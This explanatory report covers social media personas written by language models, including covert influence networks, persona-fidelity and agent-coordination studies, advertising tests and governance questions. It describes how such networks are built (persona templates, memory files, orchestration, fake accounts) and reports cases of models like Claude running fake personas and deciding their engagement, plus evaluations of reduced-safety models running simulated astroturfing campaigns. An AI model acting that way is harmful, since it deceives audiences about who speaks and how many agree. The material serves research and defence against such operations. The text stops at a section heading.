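# Social media personas generated by language models: advertising, public information, covert influence and their governance

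## What generated personas are and how one system runs many of them

A generated persona is an invented character for whom a language model writes social media posts. The character has a name, a biography, opinions and a writing style, and other users see it as another account in their feed. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. One model can answer thousands of different prompts in a day, so it can write as a retired nurse for one account and as a student on another continent for the next. A persona network is a set of accounts that show different generated personas but have a single operator.

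People used false identities online long before language models could generate them. A sockpuppet is an account that somebody runs under an invented identity, often to agree with their other accounts. Astroturfing means making sponsored support look like spontaneous support from ordinary people; the word comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on "grassroots". Astroturfing often involves sockpuppets, but a company can also pay real people to write letters. An influence operation is any organised effort to shape opinion or decisions, and a covert one hides who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for covert or deceptive efforts. In the broader sense, a health ministry that campaigns for vaccination under its own name also runs an influence operation, and it could use much of the same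 software. Social media companies use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. The term concerns conduct, so it can apply to a network even if every post is true.

A persona network involves five parties. The client is the company, party or state that the network serves. The operator runs the network and may be a department of the client or a hired firm. The sale of covert influence operations is called influence-for-hire. The provider is the company that makes the language model. A provider that also hosts the model can see how the operator uses it and can close the operator's account. It can't see how the operator uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The platform, such as Facebook or X, sees the accounts and what they do, but not the prompts. The audience sees only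 the posts, unless the operator offers disclosure, which means stating that the persona is artificial, who pays for it, or both. Nobody outside the operation can see all of it, and much of what the public knows comes from a provider or a platform describing the part it could see.

In the 2010s people did most of this work by hand. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organisation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) recounts that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of what the agency posted there in 2016, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. An article in Lawfare describes a covert pro-American network that had emerged as early as 2017 and whose fake personas had AI-generated profile pictures. Software could generate faces before it could produce convincing conversation. After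 a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, Goldstein and his co-authors forecast the effects of cheap machine-written text. They expected more propagandists and more varied ones, an advantage for hired firms that automated their writing, larger campaigns, and cheaper testing of messages across platforms. They also thought that new tactics such as one-on-one chatbots might appear, and that messages would read better than those written by a foreigner with a weak grasp of the language. The forecast about scale has held up better than the one about quality. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI-enabled campaigns had gained speed and scale while their content stayed crude.

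### The steps of the system

Most of the 2023 forecasts were about writing. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a commercial "influence-as-a-service" business also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. The business served clients in several countries, all outside the United States, and kept a separate portfolio of messages for each. The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's fuller account, reports at least four distinct campaigns. One set of messages praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others dealt with energy security for European readers and cultural identity for Iranian ones, supported Albanian figures, or promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya.

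The case is a useful guide to how a persona network works because a provider could see its operation from the inside. Running such a network involves six steps: describing the personas, keeping a record of what they have done, writing their posts, deciding when they act, getting accounts to post from, and measuring the results. People and models divide the work differently at each step.

Each persona starts with a short description that goes into the prompt whenever the character has to speak. This description can be simple. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) used a template with age, gender and four behavioural fields (ideology, communication style, tone, and an instruction such as "agree" or "disagree"). Someone still has to decide whom the client wants to reach and what the characters should believe, but the model can invent the details. Anthropic reports that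 the operator had Claude create and maintain the personas, among other tasks.

A language model also carries nothing over from one request to the next unless the surrounding software puts it back into the prompt. Without that, a persona who mentioned two daughters in March might claim to be childless in May. The operator in the 2025 case solved this with structured data files. According to researchers quoted by The Hacker News, the files let the operator track and update each persona's attributes, past engagement and narrative themes across many accounts at once, and kept the characters consistent between platforms. Once a person has designed these records, the software maintains them, replacing the notes and shift handovers a human team would use.

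Once a persona has a description and a memory, comment writing is simple to set up. The software builds a prompt from the persona, the relevant history, the post to answer and the client's position on the subject, and the model returns a comment. Claude wrote in the persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for image-generation tools and evaluated the resulting pictures. People supply the position to be argued, and in a cautious operation they approve each post before it goes out. They no longer need writers fluent in each audience's language, a requirement that used to limit how many countries one firm could serve.

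Orchestration means deciding which account posts, replies, likes or shares, and when. In older networks a person kept the schedule or wrote fixed rules. A rule can make an account share everything a certain page publishes, but it can't judge whether a particular persona, working for a particular client, has any reason to answer a stranger's post about gas prices. In the 2025 case, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore specific posts by other users. Anthropic called this use of the model "especially novel". A firm that automates only the writing still has to pay someone to read the feeds and pick out the posts worth answering, and how much that person can read soon limits the size of the network. If a model does the reading too, the network can grow until something else limits it.

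Getting accounts may become the constraint on running generated personas. A model can write a biography, but somebody has to register, buy or rent the account, and the platform decides whether to allow it. There is a long-standing market for fake accounts and engagement. Each year since 2019, researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies strategic communications, have bought fake engagement from commercial sellers for their own non-political test posts to see whether platforms would detect and remove it. In the sixth round, they found such manipulation still widely available across platforms. Goldstein and his co-authors listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a means of distribution and an audience open to the message. Better language models do not directly provide the means of distribution.

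The last step is measurement. The software counts likes, replies, followers or uses of a hashtag, the operator reports the figures to the client, and either a person or the model adjusts the next round. Somebody has to decide what counts as success, and the figures that are easiest to collect are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. In the 2025 case, the network engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of its content went viral. According to Anthropic, the operator wanted sustained contact and the promotion of moderate political views, so a lack of viral posts would not have counted as failure. But the number of accounts engaged measures the network's own activity and doesn't show how many people wrote back or believed what they read.

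This case also calls for care because the whole account comes from one company, which banned the users involved and named neither the operator nor the clients. The company judged the messages consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that any state was involved. However, a provider is about the best source on how the system worked, since the instructions passed through its own service. Interest in such systems has persisted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes influence operations among its seven areas of misuse.

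Olejnik, writing four months after Anthropic's disclosure, describes three stages leading to full autonomy. In the first, which the paper treats as current, humans approve content and bots carry out scripts. In the second, agents will react to trends within set bounds while humans choose whom to engage and how. The third, full autonomy, follows in the medium term. The 2025 operation does not fit this timetable well. People had built the system and set its political aims, but Claude was already making tactical choices that Olejnik's scheme leaves to humans even in the second stage.

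### How well a small model stays in character

Claude runs on its provider's servers, and the provider caught the operator. An operator running a model on their own computer would avoid that risk, if a model small enough to run there could do the work. Olejnik tested whether such a model could do the writing step, using high-end consumer hardware and no human raters.

The experiment used 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the most convincing comment. Each thread had a short opening post and a marked winning comment. Eight personas replied to every thread: two moderates, one on the left, one on the right, two on the far left and two on the far right. Their manners also varied. One moderate was empathetic and motivational and was told to agree, while one far-right persona was aggressive and sarcastic and was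 told to disagree. Some combinations were deliberately awkward, such as a right-wing persona meant to be both empathetic and sarcastic.

Four models played each persona. Google's Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 are open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The fourth, Gemini Nano, comes inside Google's Chrome browser. Each model worked in two modes. In response mode, it read the opening post and replied to it. In engagement mode, it also read the winning comment and replied to that instead, usually arguing with the commenter. The eight personas each replied in 180 threads, which gave 1,440 replies per model in each mode and 11,520 in total, none of them a refusal.

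Another language model then graded everything. The central measure was persona fidelity (PF), the plain average of three marks from 1 to 5:

PF = (style + tone + stance) / 3

A reply with 5 for style, 4 for tone and 3 for political stance would get a PF of 4. In the paper's example, the aggressive and sarcastic far-right persona answers a thread about whether the chicken or the egg came first. The judge gave the reply 5 on all three, for the maximum PF of 5. A second measure, ideological adherence, is a weighted sum of how well the content matches the persona's politics (60%), how forcefully the reply expresses them (30%) and whether it contains typical markers of that camp, such as nationalist themes for the far right (10%). The first two parts run from 1 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the scale goes from 0.9 to 4.6. The chicken-and-egg reply got 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, also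 the maximum. Replies from the four far-left and far-right personas were also counted as "extreme" if they had a force of 4 or 5 and contained a marker.

| Model | Persona fidelity: response / engagement | Ideological adherence: response / engagement | Extreme replies: response / engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 4.20 / 4.21 | 3.47 / 3.95 | 49.4% / 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 4.39 / 4.34 | 3.75 / 4.05 | 63.5% / 85.4% |
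| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.13 / 4.14 | 3.45 / 3.88 | 43.3% / 72.5% |
| Qwen3 | 4.07 / 4.05 | 3.39 / 3.92 | 42.4% / 69.2% |

One of Olejnik's two main findings from these figures is "persona-over-model", meaning that the persona's description matters more than the choice of model. The choice of model accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in fidelity and adherence, while differences between personas were much larger. In engagement mode, the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme replies 94 to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 37 to 67% for the empathetic, analytical far-right persona. The judge also scored every reply both with and without the thread in view. Seeing the thread raised the fidelity score of the empathetic, motivational moderate by 0.47 points in engagement mode, but lowered that of the empathetic, sarcastic right-winger by 0.59 points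 in response mode. A persona with conflicting traits seems harder to maintain when its replies have to fit a real conversation.

If this holds, an operator could replace one model with another without much loss, but the evidence is thin. The statistical test compared only eight persona averages per model, which is too few to rule out moderate differences, and no matching test used persona as the factor. The three models of known size are also similar in size, so the result is weak evidence of how a much larger or smaller model would compare.

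The other finding is that engagement acts as a stressor. When the personas had an opponent to answer, adherence rose for every model and extreme replies became far more common, while fidelity hardly changed. This is plausible, since people also sound more partisan in a quarrel than in an opening statement. But part of the rise could come from the grading, because in engagement mode the judge read each reply alongside the argument it answered, which may have made the reply look more ideological.

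The weakest point of the design is that a single model, Qwen3, did all the judging and was also one of the four writers. It does not seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest fidelity scores in both modes. Its scoring was also consistent, as repeating the grading with the randomness switched off changed the average scores by at most 0.06 points. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and without human marks to compare them with, there is no way to tell whether these are. The printed example raises doubts, because the judge gave full marks for far-right politics to a sneer about chickens, even though it described the subject as neutral. Its explanations also quote phrases, such as "liberal mental gymnastics", that do not appear in the printed reply. Six separate grading passes all quote from the same missing text, so the paper most likely printed a different reply from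 the one the judge read, and the judge did not make the phrases up. Either way, readers cannot check the score against the reply.

The experiment was also limited to one forum, one language, short replies and conversations of no more than three turns, as Olejnik mostly acknowledges. The models were poor at keeping to a requested length of about 300 characters. In response mode, only 3 to 25% of replies came within a fifth of that length. The paper concludes that fully automated influence operations are technically feasible on such hardware, and that the obstacle is the effort of putting the parts together. This is a fair conclusion about the writing step, but it is a projection for the rest of the system, because the experiment did not include lasting memory, orchestration or accounts and posted nothing to a live platform.

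### Coordination without a central scheduler

In Anthropic's 2025 case, one system directed all the accounts, but control could instead be spread across the personas. Each persona could be an agent, a language model running in a loop with its own memory and a list of actions it may take. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to examine whether such agents would work together without anyone scheduling them.

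The researchers built an artificial social network, similar to Twitter, with 50 model-driven agents. Ten were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they were given at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles derived from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, share or follow. The researchers tested three settings, running each three times. In the first, the campaigners had a common goal but were not told who their teammates were. In the second, teammate awareness, the prompt named their teammates. In the third, collective decision-making, the campaigners also met in a private channel every five rounds, where they reviewed performance figures and proposed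 three recommendations each. A separate agent condensed these into a shared list of five strategies.

Most of the change came from the list of names. With only a common goal, 82% of the campaigners' shares went to posts by other campaigners. This rose to 96% once they knew their teammates, and was 94% with meetings. Density, the proportion of possible links between campaigners that existed, rose from 0.74 to 0.89 with names and stayed there with meetings. Meetings did increase the overlap in what pairs of campaigners shared, which was 0.28 with only a common goal, 0.31 with names and 0.35 with meetings, compared with 0.11 among ordinary users. Comments between campaigners also grew steadily warmer. In the meetings, the agents came up with strategies familiar from human campaigns, such as boosting posts that already did well and keeping to common phrases. Agents without meetings picked up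 some of the same habits by copying. One explained a share by noting that several teammates had already engaged with the post.

The effect on the simulated audience was smaller and less consistent. Ordinary users shared the average campaign post 0.75 times under the common goal, 1.02 times with teammate awareness and 1.19 times with meetings. They commented no more often, and the campaign did not reach a broader mix of users who interacted with it. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 42% to 47% and then 54%, but the first figure varied so much between runs that the increase is uncertain. More than 80% of sympathetic users took up the hashtag after ten or fewer exposures, while opponents needed many more.

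It is debatable how much of this should be called "emergent". Orlando and colleagues stress that no human guided the agents' actions, which is true within a run, but people had given the agents the goal, the hashtag and, in two settings, the membership list. The campaigners were also tightly linked from the beginning, as one would expect of ten agents with the same instructions in a population of 50. The audience consisted of language models, which may be far readier than people to repeat a hashtag. The narrow finding that applies best to real networks is that an operator may not need a scheduler or a planning process to coordinate accounts, because telling each agent who is on its side produces most of the coordination.

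### Swarms, botnets and human teams

Networks of this kind have acquired a name. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- the agents have lasting identities and memory;
- they pursue shared objectives together while varying their tone and content;
- they adjust in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say back;
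- they need very little human oversight;
- they can operate on more than one platform.

The five conditions do not cover the network's purpose or whether it deceives anyone, so only the word "malicious" conveys that part of the meaning. An openly labelled public-information network could satisfy all five. The paper acknowledges that AI tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might widen civic participation. Whether swarms threaten democracy, as the paper argues, depends on their reach and persuasiveness, which the definition does not establish.

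On social media, a botnet is a large number of accounts that follow scripts. (In computer security, the word usually means a network of hijacked machines.) The accounts repeat and amplify messages, which can push a slogan up a trending list, but they do not hold conversations, and they keep doing the same thing until someone rewrites the script. A botnet of any size therefore fails the second and third conditions for a swarm.

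A human team that uses AI is harder to distinguish from a swarm because their posts may be identical. The difference is who makes the decisions. If staff read the feeds, choose what to answer, ask a model for a draft and publish it themselves, the model only speeds up their writing, and the size of the operation still depends on how many people it employs. Such a team fails the fourth condition. Oversight comes in degrees, so an operator can move from a team to a swarm gradually, by approving every post at first, then a sample, then only the weekly plan.

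Anthropic's 2025 case partly meets the definition. The system had lasting personas with stored histories, worked on two platforms, and used accounts with different voices to serve common aims. It reacted to individual posts as they appeared, although there is no public evidence that it learned from its results. Anthropic writes of users who "semi-autonomously" orchestrate such systems, which falls short of the definition's requirement on oversight.

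Providers have begun to test how little oversight a current model would need. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for its Claude Mythos Preview model of April 2026, reports that the model still required substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively alone. Later in 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a revised test. The model gets simulated social media platforms, tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and the task of running a campaign over several simulated weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit activity. One scenario is an astroturfing campaign to depress turnout for a candidate, and the other is a campaign to inflame divisions within a country. To measure ability apart from willingness, the company used a variant with reduced safety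 training. At the highest difficulty, this variant's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Claude Mythos 5. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

Those scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with the higher of its two risk thresholds for manipulation. A model at that threshold can run deceptive operations from end to end with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. Anthropic still recorded the result as inconclusive, because the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish levels of ability near the threshold, and because Claude simulated the users whose trust the model had to win.

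## What dual use means here and when a persona deceives

The abilities that Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos 5.1 also have honest uses. A model that can keep many characters distinct for weeks could play the customers in a course for call-centre staff, or the residents of a town in a rehearsal for a flood warning. Dual use means serving both legitimate and harmful ends. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that researchers argued about dual use in nuclear and life science long before language models existed. With generated personas, the term can apply to a component, a complete system or an operator, and a remedy for one may do little about the others.

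### Component, system and operator

The dual-use component is a language model that can write in character. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tried to make small open-weight models reply to posts as particular real users would, so that social scientists could use them as stand-ins for people. They also warn that better simulation could help someone produce large volumes of posts that seem to come from many authentic users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which describes a way to generate realistic simulated users for testing customer-support agents and similar software, similarly acknowledges that its method could make deceptive systems more convincing, and recommends task screening and safety filters. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of published persona experiments, stresses access controls and ethical guidelines for persona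 datasets.

Such controls only work if somebody can refuse access. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, put about a million generated personas online for anyone to use, and the makers of open-weight models can't screen their use either. The provider of a hosted model can screen requests, but a request for three sentences in the voice of a retired nurse looks the same whether the sentences will end up in a novel, a questionnaire test or a Facebook group. A rule strict enough to stop much misuse would therefore also block a lot of honest work.

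A complete system adds stored histories, orchestration and accounts, and an operator could run the same system openly or covertly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case close to this. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Their users translated and wrote material for Rybar's own branded accounts, and apparently also for accounts on X and Telegram that showed no connection with Rybar. Only readers of the branded accounts could see whose view they were getting. The useful remedy here is a rule about how accounts present themselves, and the platform is best placed to enforce it because the model provider may be unable to tell open use from covert use.

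Dual use can also describe an operator that sells both covert influence and ordinary advertising. OpenAI (2025) reported on an operation behind a news brand called Newstop Africa that also generated promotional material for what looked like a range of Russian companies. Some of this commercial work was itself dubious, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI judged the mixture consistent with a company that sells covert influence alongside more traditional advertising. In two of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic likewise found a working advertising or marketing firm behind the operation. If a platform deletes the covert accounts, such a firm keeps its staff, software and other customers, and can start again. Remedies therefore have to reach the business, for example through duties to record who the clients are and penalties for both the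 firm and the client.

### Four ways to mislead an audience

A persona can mislead people about who is speaking, who pays, how many independent people agree, and whether a human is present. Under the definition of influence operations that Anthropic uses, operators typically conceal an activity's "origin, sponsorship, or coordination". These roughly match the first three, but the definition does not mention human presence. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act out personas, takes the position that autonomous systems in public use should always disclose that they are artificial, but a network could follow that rule and still hide who pays for it.

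Misleading people in these four ways is different from spreading false content. A politician who lies under their own name does only the latter, while a persona network can mislead people in all four ways even if everything it says about its subject is true. For example, it can mislead them about the number of independent voices. Suppose buyers are twice as likely to praise a kettle if it is good as if it is bad. Each independent review praising the kettle then doubles the odds that it is good, and ten such reviews multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one operator wrote all ten, and would have written them about any kettle, they leave the odds unchanged. A reader who takes them as independent becomes confident without good reason, even if the kettle is excellent.

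The table applies the four questions to some familiar kinds of account.

| Does the account mislead people about... | Who is speaking? | Who pays? | How many people agree? | Whether a human is present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous human | Only if they invent a background | Only if they hide a payment | No, with a single account | No |
| Labelled brand character | No | No | No | Only if the label omits that a model writes the replies |
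| Satirical account | Only readers who miss the joke | Only if it has a hidden sponsor | No | Possibly, if a model writes the jokes |
| A hundred unlabelled "customers" run by a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who posts under a pseudonym withholds their name without giving a false account of themselves. Most readers know that a username is not a legal name, and the opinions belong to a real person. The person does deceive readers if they falsely claim to be a nurse, or open a second account to agree with the first. A brand character is invented but deceives nobody, because readers know that a company made it up. Satire depends on readers seeing through the pretence, so a satirist whose posts people believe has usually failed. But a party that secretly pays for satire about its rival misleads readers about the payment, even if they all get the joke.

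If the hundred customers' posts are tagged "written with AI", readers could still think that a hundred real buyers each used a chatbot to polish a review. Naming the manufacturer on every post does more, because readers who keep seeing the same sponsor will probably stop counting the accounts as separate opinions. To deal with all four, a label has to make clear both that the character is invented and whom it serves.

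### One template for a minister and for shops

Anthropic describes a Kenyan case, which it calls GTG-54004, in which one operator used the same method for political and commercial work. The operator, whose identity is unknown, gave Claude topics, talking points and hashtags and told it to write batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous grassroots comment. Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 general election. Under a marketing name, the operator used the same template word for word for retail brands. In one job, the operator had a promotional message turned into posts that seemed to come from ordinary users, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic thought the network was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence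 of government involvement.

The electricity posts praised a real event. *No Electricity Price Increase as Kenya Power Drops Tariff Review Plan* (Kamau, 2026) reported that the power company had applied in March for a review that could have raised prices from July, and that Wandayi announced the withdrawal on 3 June. The minister said the aim was to protect livelihoods. *Kenya Power shelves bid to hike electricity cost after uproar* (Kamau and Nyarianya) reported that the government yielded to public pressure and told the company to withdraw. The posts thus gave the minister credit that arguably belonged to the people who had complained. They were clearly deceptive in giving the impression that many Kenyans had each decided to thank him.

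Changing one feature of the case at a time shows what each contributes to the wrong. The operator changed one by replacing the minister with a shop. The posts mislead readers in the same ways, but the harm is different. A shopper who trusts fake praise may waste some money and will often find out. Fake political support gives readers a wrong picture of what other citizens want, which they can't easily check. If officials act on it, the harm reaches people who never saw the posts. That makes the political job worse, but the commercial one is still deceptive, and advertising law has its own rules about it.

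If the tariff story had been invented, the posts would have deceived readers about events as well as about who was behind the posts. Correcting the story would not have removed the fake crowd. Naming the sponsor on every post would have reduced the deception much more, because readers expect a minister's paid supporters to praise the minister and can discount what they say. The supporters would still have been fictional, but the posts would have been much less misleading about public opinion.

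Replacing Claude with fifty paid writers would put humans behind the posts, but the payment would still be secret and the enthusiasm still bought. Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to manipulate narratives, so the trade does not depend on language models. Claude mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity, since the operator had already settled the messages. A milder case would be fifty real people who were glad about the tariff decision and chose to post text the campaign had drafted. The speakers and their opinions would be genuine, as with a form letter to a member of parliament, and only the campaign's part in the wording would be hidden.

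The size of the audience affects how much harm posts do, but not whether they are deceptive. Anthropic put the network in Category One, the lowest of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. The company concluded that the network had not reached or influenced any real people. If so, it did little damage, but its posts were still deceptive.

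### The argument that the tool is neutral

Since one template served both a minister and shops, a software maker could say that the template was never the problem. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Moral judgement applies to what people do with a tool, because a tool does nothing by itself.
2. People can use persona software honestly, for example for labelled characters or for research.
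3. Whether a use deceives depends on choices the operator makes, such as labelling accounts and naming the client, and the software leaves those choices open.
4. So persona software is neither honest nor deceptive in itself.
5. Rules should apply only to things that are open to moral judgement.
6. So rules should apply to the uses of persona software and leave the software alone.

The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because people also design and sell tools. A firm that builds a product for a use it knows to be deceptive can't pass all the blame to its customers. The fifth premise is doubtful, since governments restrict explosives for being dangerous without considering them wicked. One can accept something like the conclusion for other reasons, as Luo and colleagues do for simulations of whole populations. They want to limit the conditions under which simulations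 may inform important decisions, not the technology itself. They still recognize that the technology can be harmful, and give the example of a simulation of the crowd at a large event, which could improve evacuation plans or help an attacker do the most damage.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A critic can object that software for simulating many independent people, unlike a hammer, is built to deceive. It makes one source look like many, and that appearance is false however the operator behaves. The objection is convincing for some complete systems. Anthropic describes a commercial platform with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and a request to give one politician's account a million. It is hard to think of an honest reason to inflate a view count, since doing so is only useful if people believe the viewers exist. The designer of such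 a product has already made the choice to deceive, which the third premise leaves to the operator.

Simulating independent voices becomes deceptive only when someone presents them to people who take them for real. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had one model play 21 personas, including a young parent, a religious leader and an investigative journalist. Each persona rewrote ten news articles 30 times in succession. After every rewrite, an automated auditor checked how many of ten factual questions the text still answered correctly. The study had no outside audience, and the researchers knew that one model had written everything, so nobody mistook the results for the views of 21 people.

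This defeats the objection to the component, but not to every system built on it. A practical test for each feature is whether anyone would still want it if the audience knew everything. Persona descriptions, stored histories and scheduling pass, since a company could use them all for labelled characters, but a setting for artificial views fails.

### How faithful simulated audiences are

Researchers and companies use simulated audiences for several purposes. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) uses simulated personas to examine decisions before launch, and all the responses are synthetic. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites experiments that put model-driven users into artificial social networks to study news feeds and moderation. It argues that such work often assumes, without convincing validation, that the simulated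 population matches the real one. If the simulations reveal little about real audiences, this honest use gives the neutral-tool argument less support.

In a study by Maurya and colleagues, the young parent persona did worst, losing more than five of the ten facts on average. Maurya and colleagues classed any average loss above three as "propaganda". But the auditor also marked a fact as lost if the persona left it out, so a short, careless summary could get the same label as a deliberate distortion. The study did not compare the personas with real parents or journalists, so it shows how one model rewrites news in character, but not whether people rewrite it in a similar way.

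Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to an American attitude survey and a values survey covering 63 countries. They asked the models for each person's answers and compared these with the real ones. They did the same with a simple lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well. For individuals, they at best matched the table's accuracy on the American survey, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the values survey.

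The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. A person's politics explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% in the simulated answers. In a test of choosing which group to target, a team relying on the models would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72% of cases. Larger models were no better at this. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to personas built from demographics, so fuller descriptions might do better. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also distinguishes between matching a population and preserving individual answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an industry benchmark in which accuracy fell as the target group narrowed.

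Adding model-invented details to personas can make simulations less accurate. Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 personas for each American state from census data and had models add attributes or write full biographies. In their main example, a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. With model-written biographies, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulation, although the Republican won the actual election. The biographies often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Most of the models tested showed this leftward drift, but one leaned strongly to the right.

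Records of what real people have written help more. Schwager and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between predicted replies and the ones users actually wrote, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is closer. For one model working in English, the distance was 0.615 with no information about the user, 0.513 with a biography and 0.428 with examples of the user's earlier replies. With both kinds of information and extra training on other users' replies, the distance fell to 0.397. The remaining errors can be hard to spot because a wrong prediction can still pass as a real comment. For example, when someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user answered "Story of my life", while the trained model replied that the other person should be grateful to have a job.

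That gap between plausibility and accuracy favours deceptive uses. A company studying its customers' opinions needs simulated customers who resemble the real ones, whereas a covert operator only needs characters whom readers believe. A cheerful invented biography may work very well for the operator even if it would ruin a survey. Greater accuracy would make the honest uses more valuable but would also help covert operators. Schwager and colleagues warn that their methods could be used to impersonate real users convincingly and to tailor messages to particular groups.

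Offline simulations can also serve dishonest purposes, since an operator could test a covert campaign on simulated voters before posting anything. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated immigrant population, which one government might use to design better services and another to find the harshest workable deportation policy. When simulations inform policy, they ask that affected communities help design and check the model, that records show who commissioned it and who made each important choice, and that whoever pays for it not control its validation.

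## Advertising and commercial promotion

A company that advertises with a language model can be open about it, tell part of the truth or hide everything. In the most open case, a model drafts an advertisement that runs under the brand's own name. Labelled virtual influencers, synthetic presenters and brand accounts with automatic replies are mostly open too, although people can misread each of them. In the least open case, the company invents "ordinary users" who recommend products and customers who review them.

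An advertisement published under a brand's name needs no persona. Readers know who is speaking and who paid, and few care whether a copywriter or a model wrote it. The worry is that a model can cheaply write a separate version for each kind of reader, and that these versions might persuade people better than a single advertisement would.

### A live test of personalised advertisements

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested advertisements written by language models on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1) wrote 780 advertisements for 20 non-political articles from The Guardian. For each article, every model wrote one text for a broad audience and twelve personalised ones, using three strategies for each of four groups: women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and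 adults aged 55 and over.

The linguistic strategy matched the tone to how the target group talks. The conceptual strategy added themes that were not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers. The contextual strategy picked out parts of the article that might appeal to the group, so an advertisement for a hiking article might stress endurance for men and scenery for women. GPT-4o rated all the texts, and the researchers chose high-scoring ones for a single travel article.

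British users in each group then saw one of five versions: a picture alone, or the same picture with either the broad text or one of the personalised texts. Each version reached 482 to 816 people. The table shows the percentage who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise engaged with the advertisement.

| Group | Picture alone | Broad text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
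| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

In the researchers' statistical model, no strategy raised engagement overall, and the linguistic one lowered it among older adults. In the raw rates, the linguistic version did about six points better than the broad text among women and young adults, but the picture alone did nearly as well, so it is hard to attribute much of the gain to the wording. Meta's testing tool splits the audience into separate groups, but within each group Meta's software still shows the advertisement to the people it predicts are most likely to respond. The rates therefore reflect both the text and that selection.

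Personalised versions cost less per response in most groups. For young adults, the linguistic version was the cheapest, at €0.10 per engagement compared with €0.13 for the broad text. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often picked the broad text as most appealing. Older adults preferred the conceptual version themselves but thought their peers would like the linguistic one, which had done badly in the live test.

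A last experiment removed all targeting to see who would be shown each text. With the picture alone, 63% of the people reached were men, and adding a text in a tone meant for women cut this to 54%. A contextual text for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. But linguistic and conceptual texts for older adults reduced their share from 14% to about 8%, so an advertiser who writes for older people may reach fewer of them.

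The test covered only one article and measured likes rather than purchases, and newer models have long since surpassed the three that wrote the texts. Still, it gives little support to the idea that tailored wording is a powerful new means of persuasion. Low cost looks like the more important commercial advantage, and companies that would rather not appear as the advertiser benefit from it just as much.

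### Virtual influencers, presenters and automatic replies

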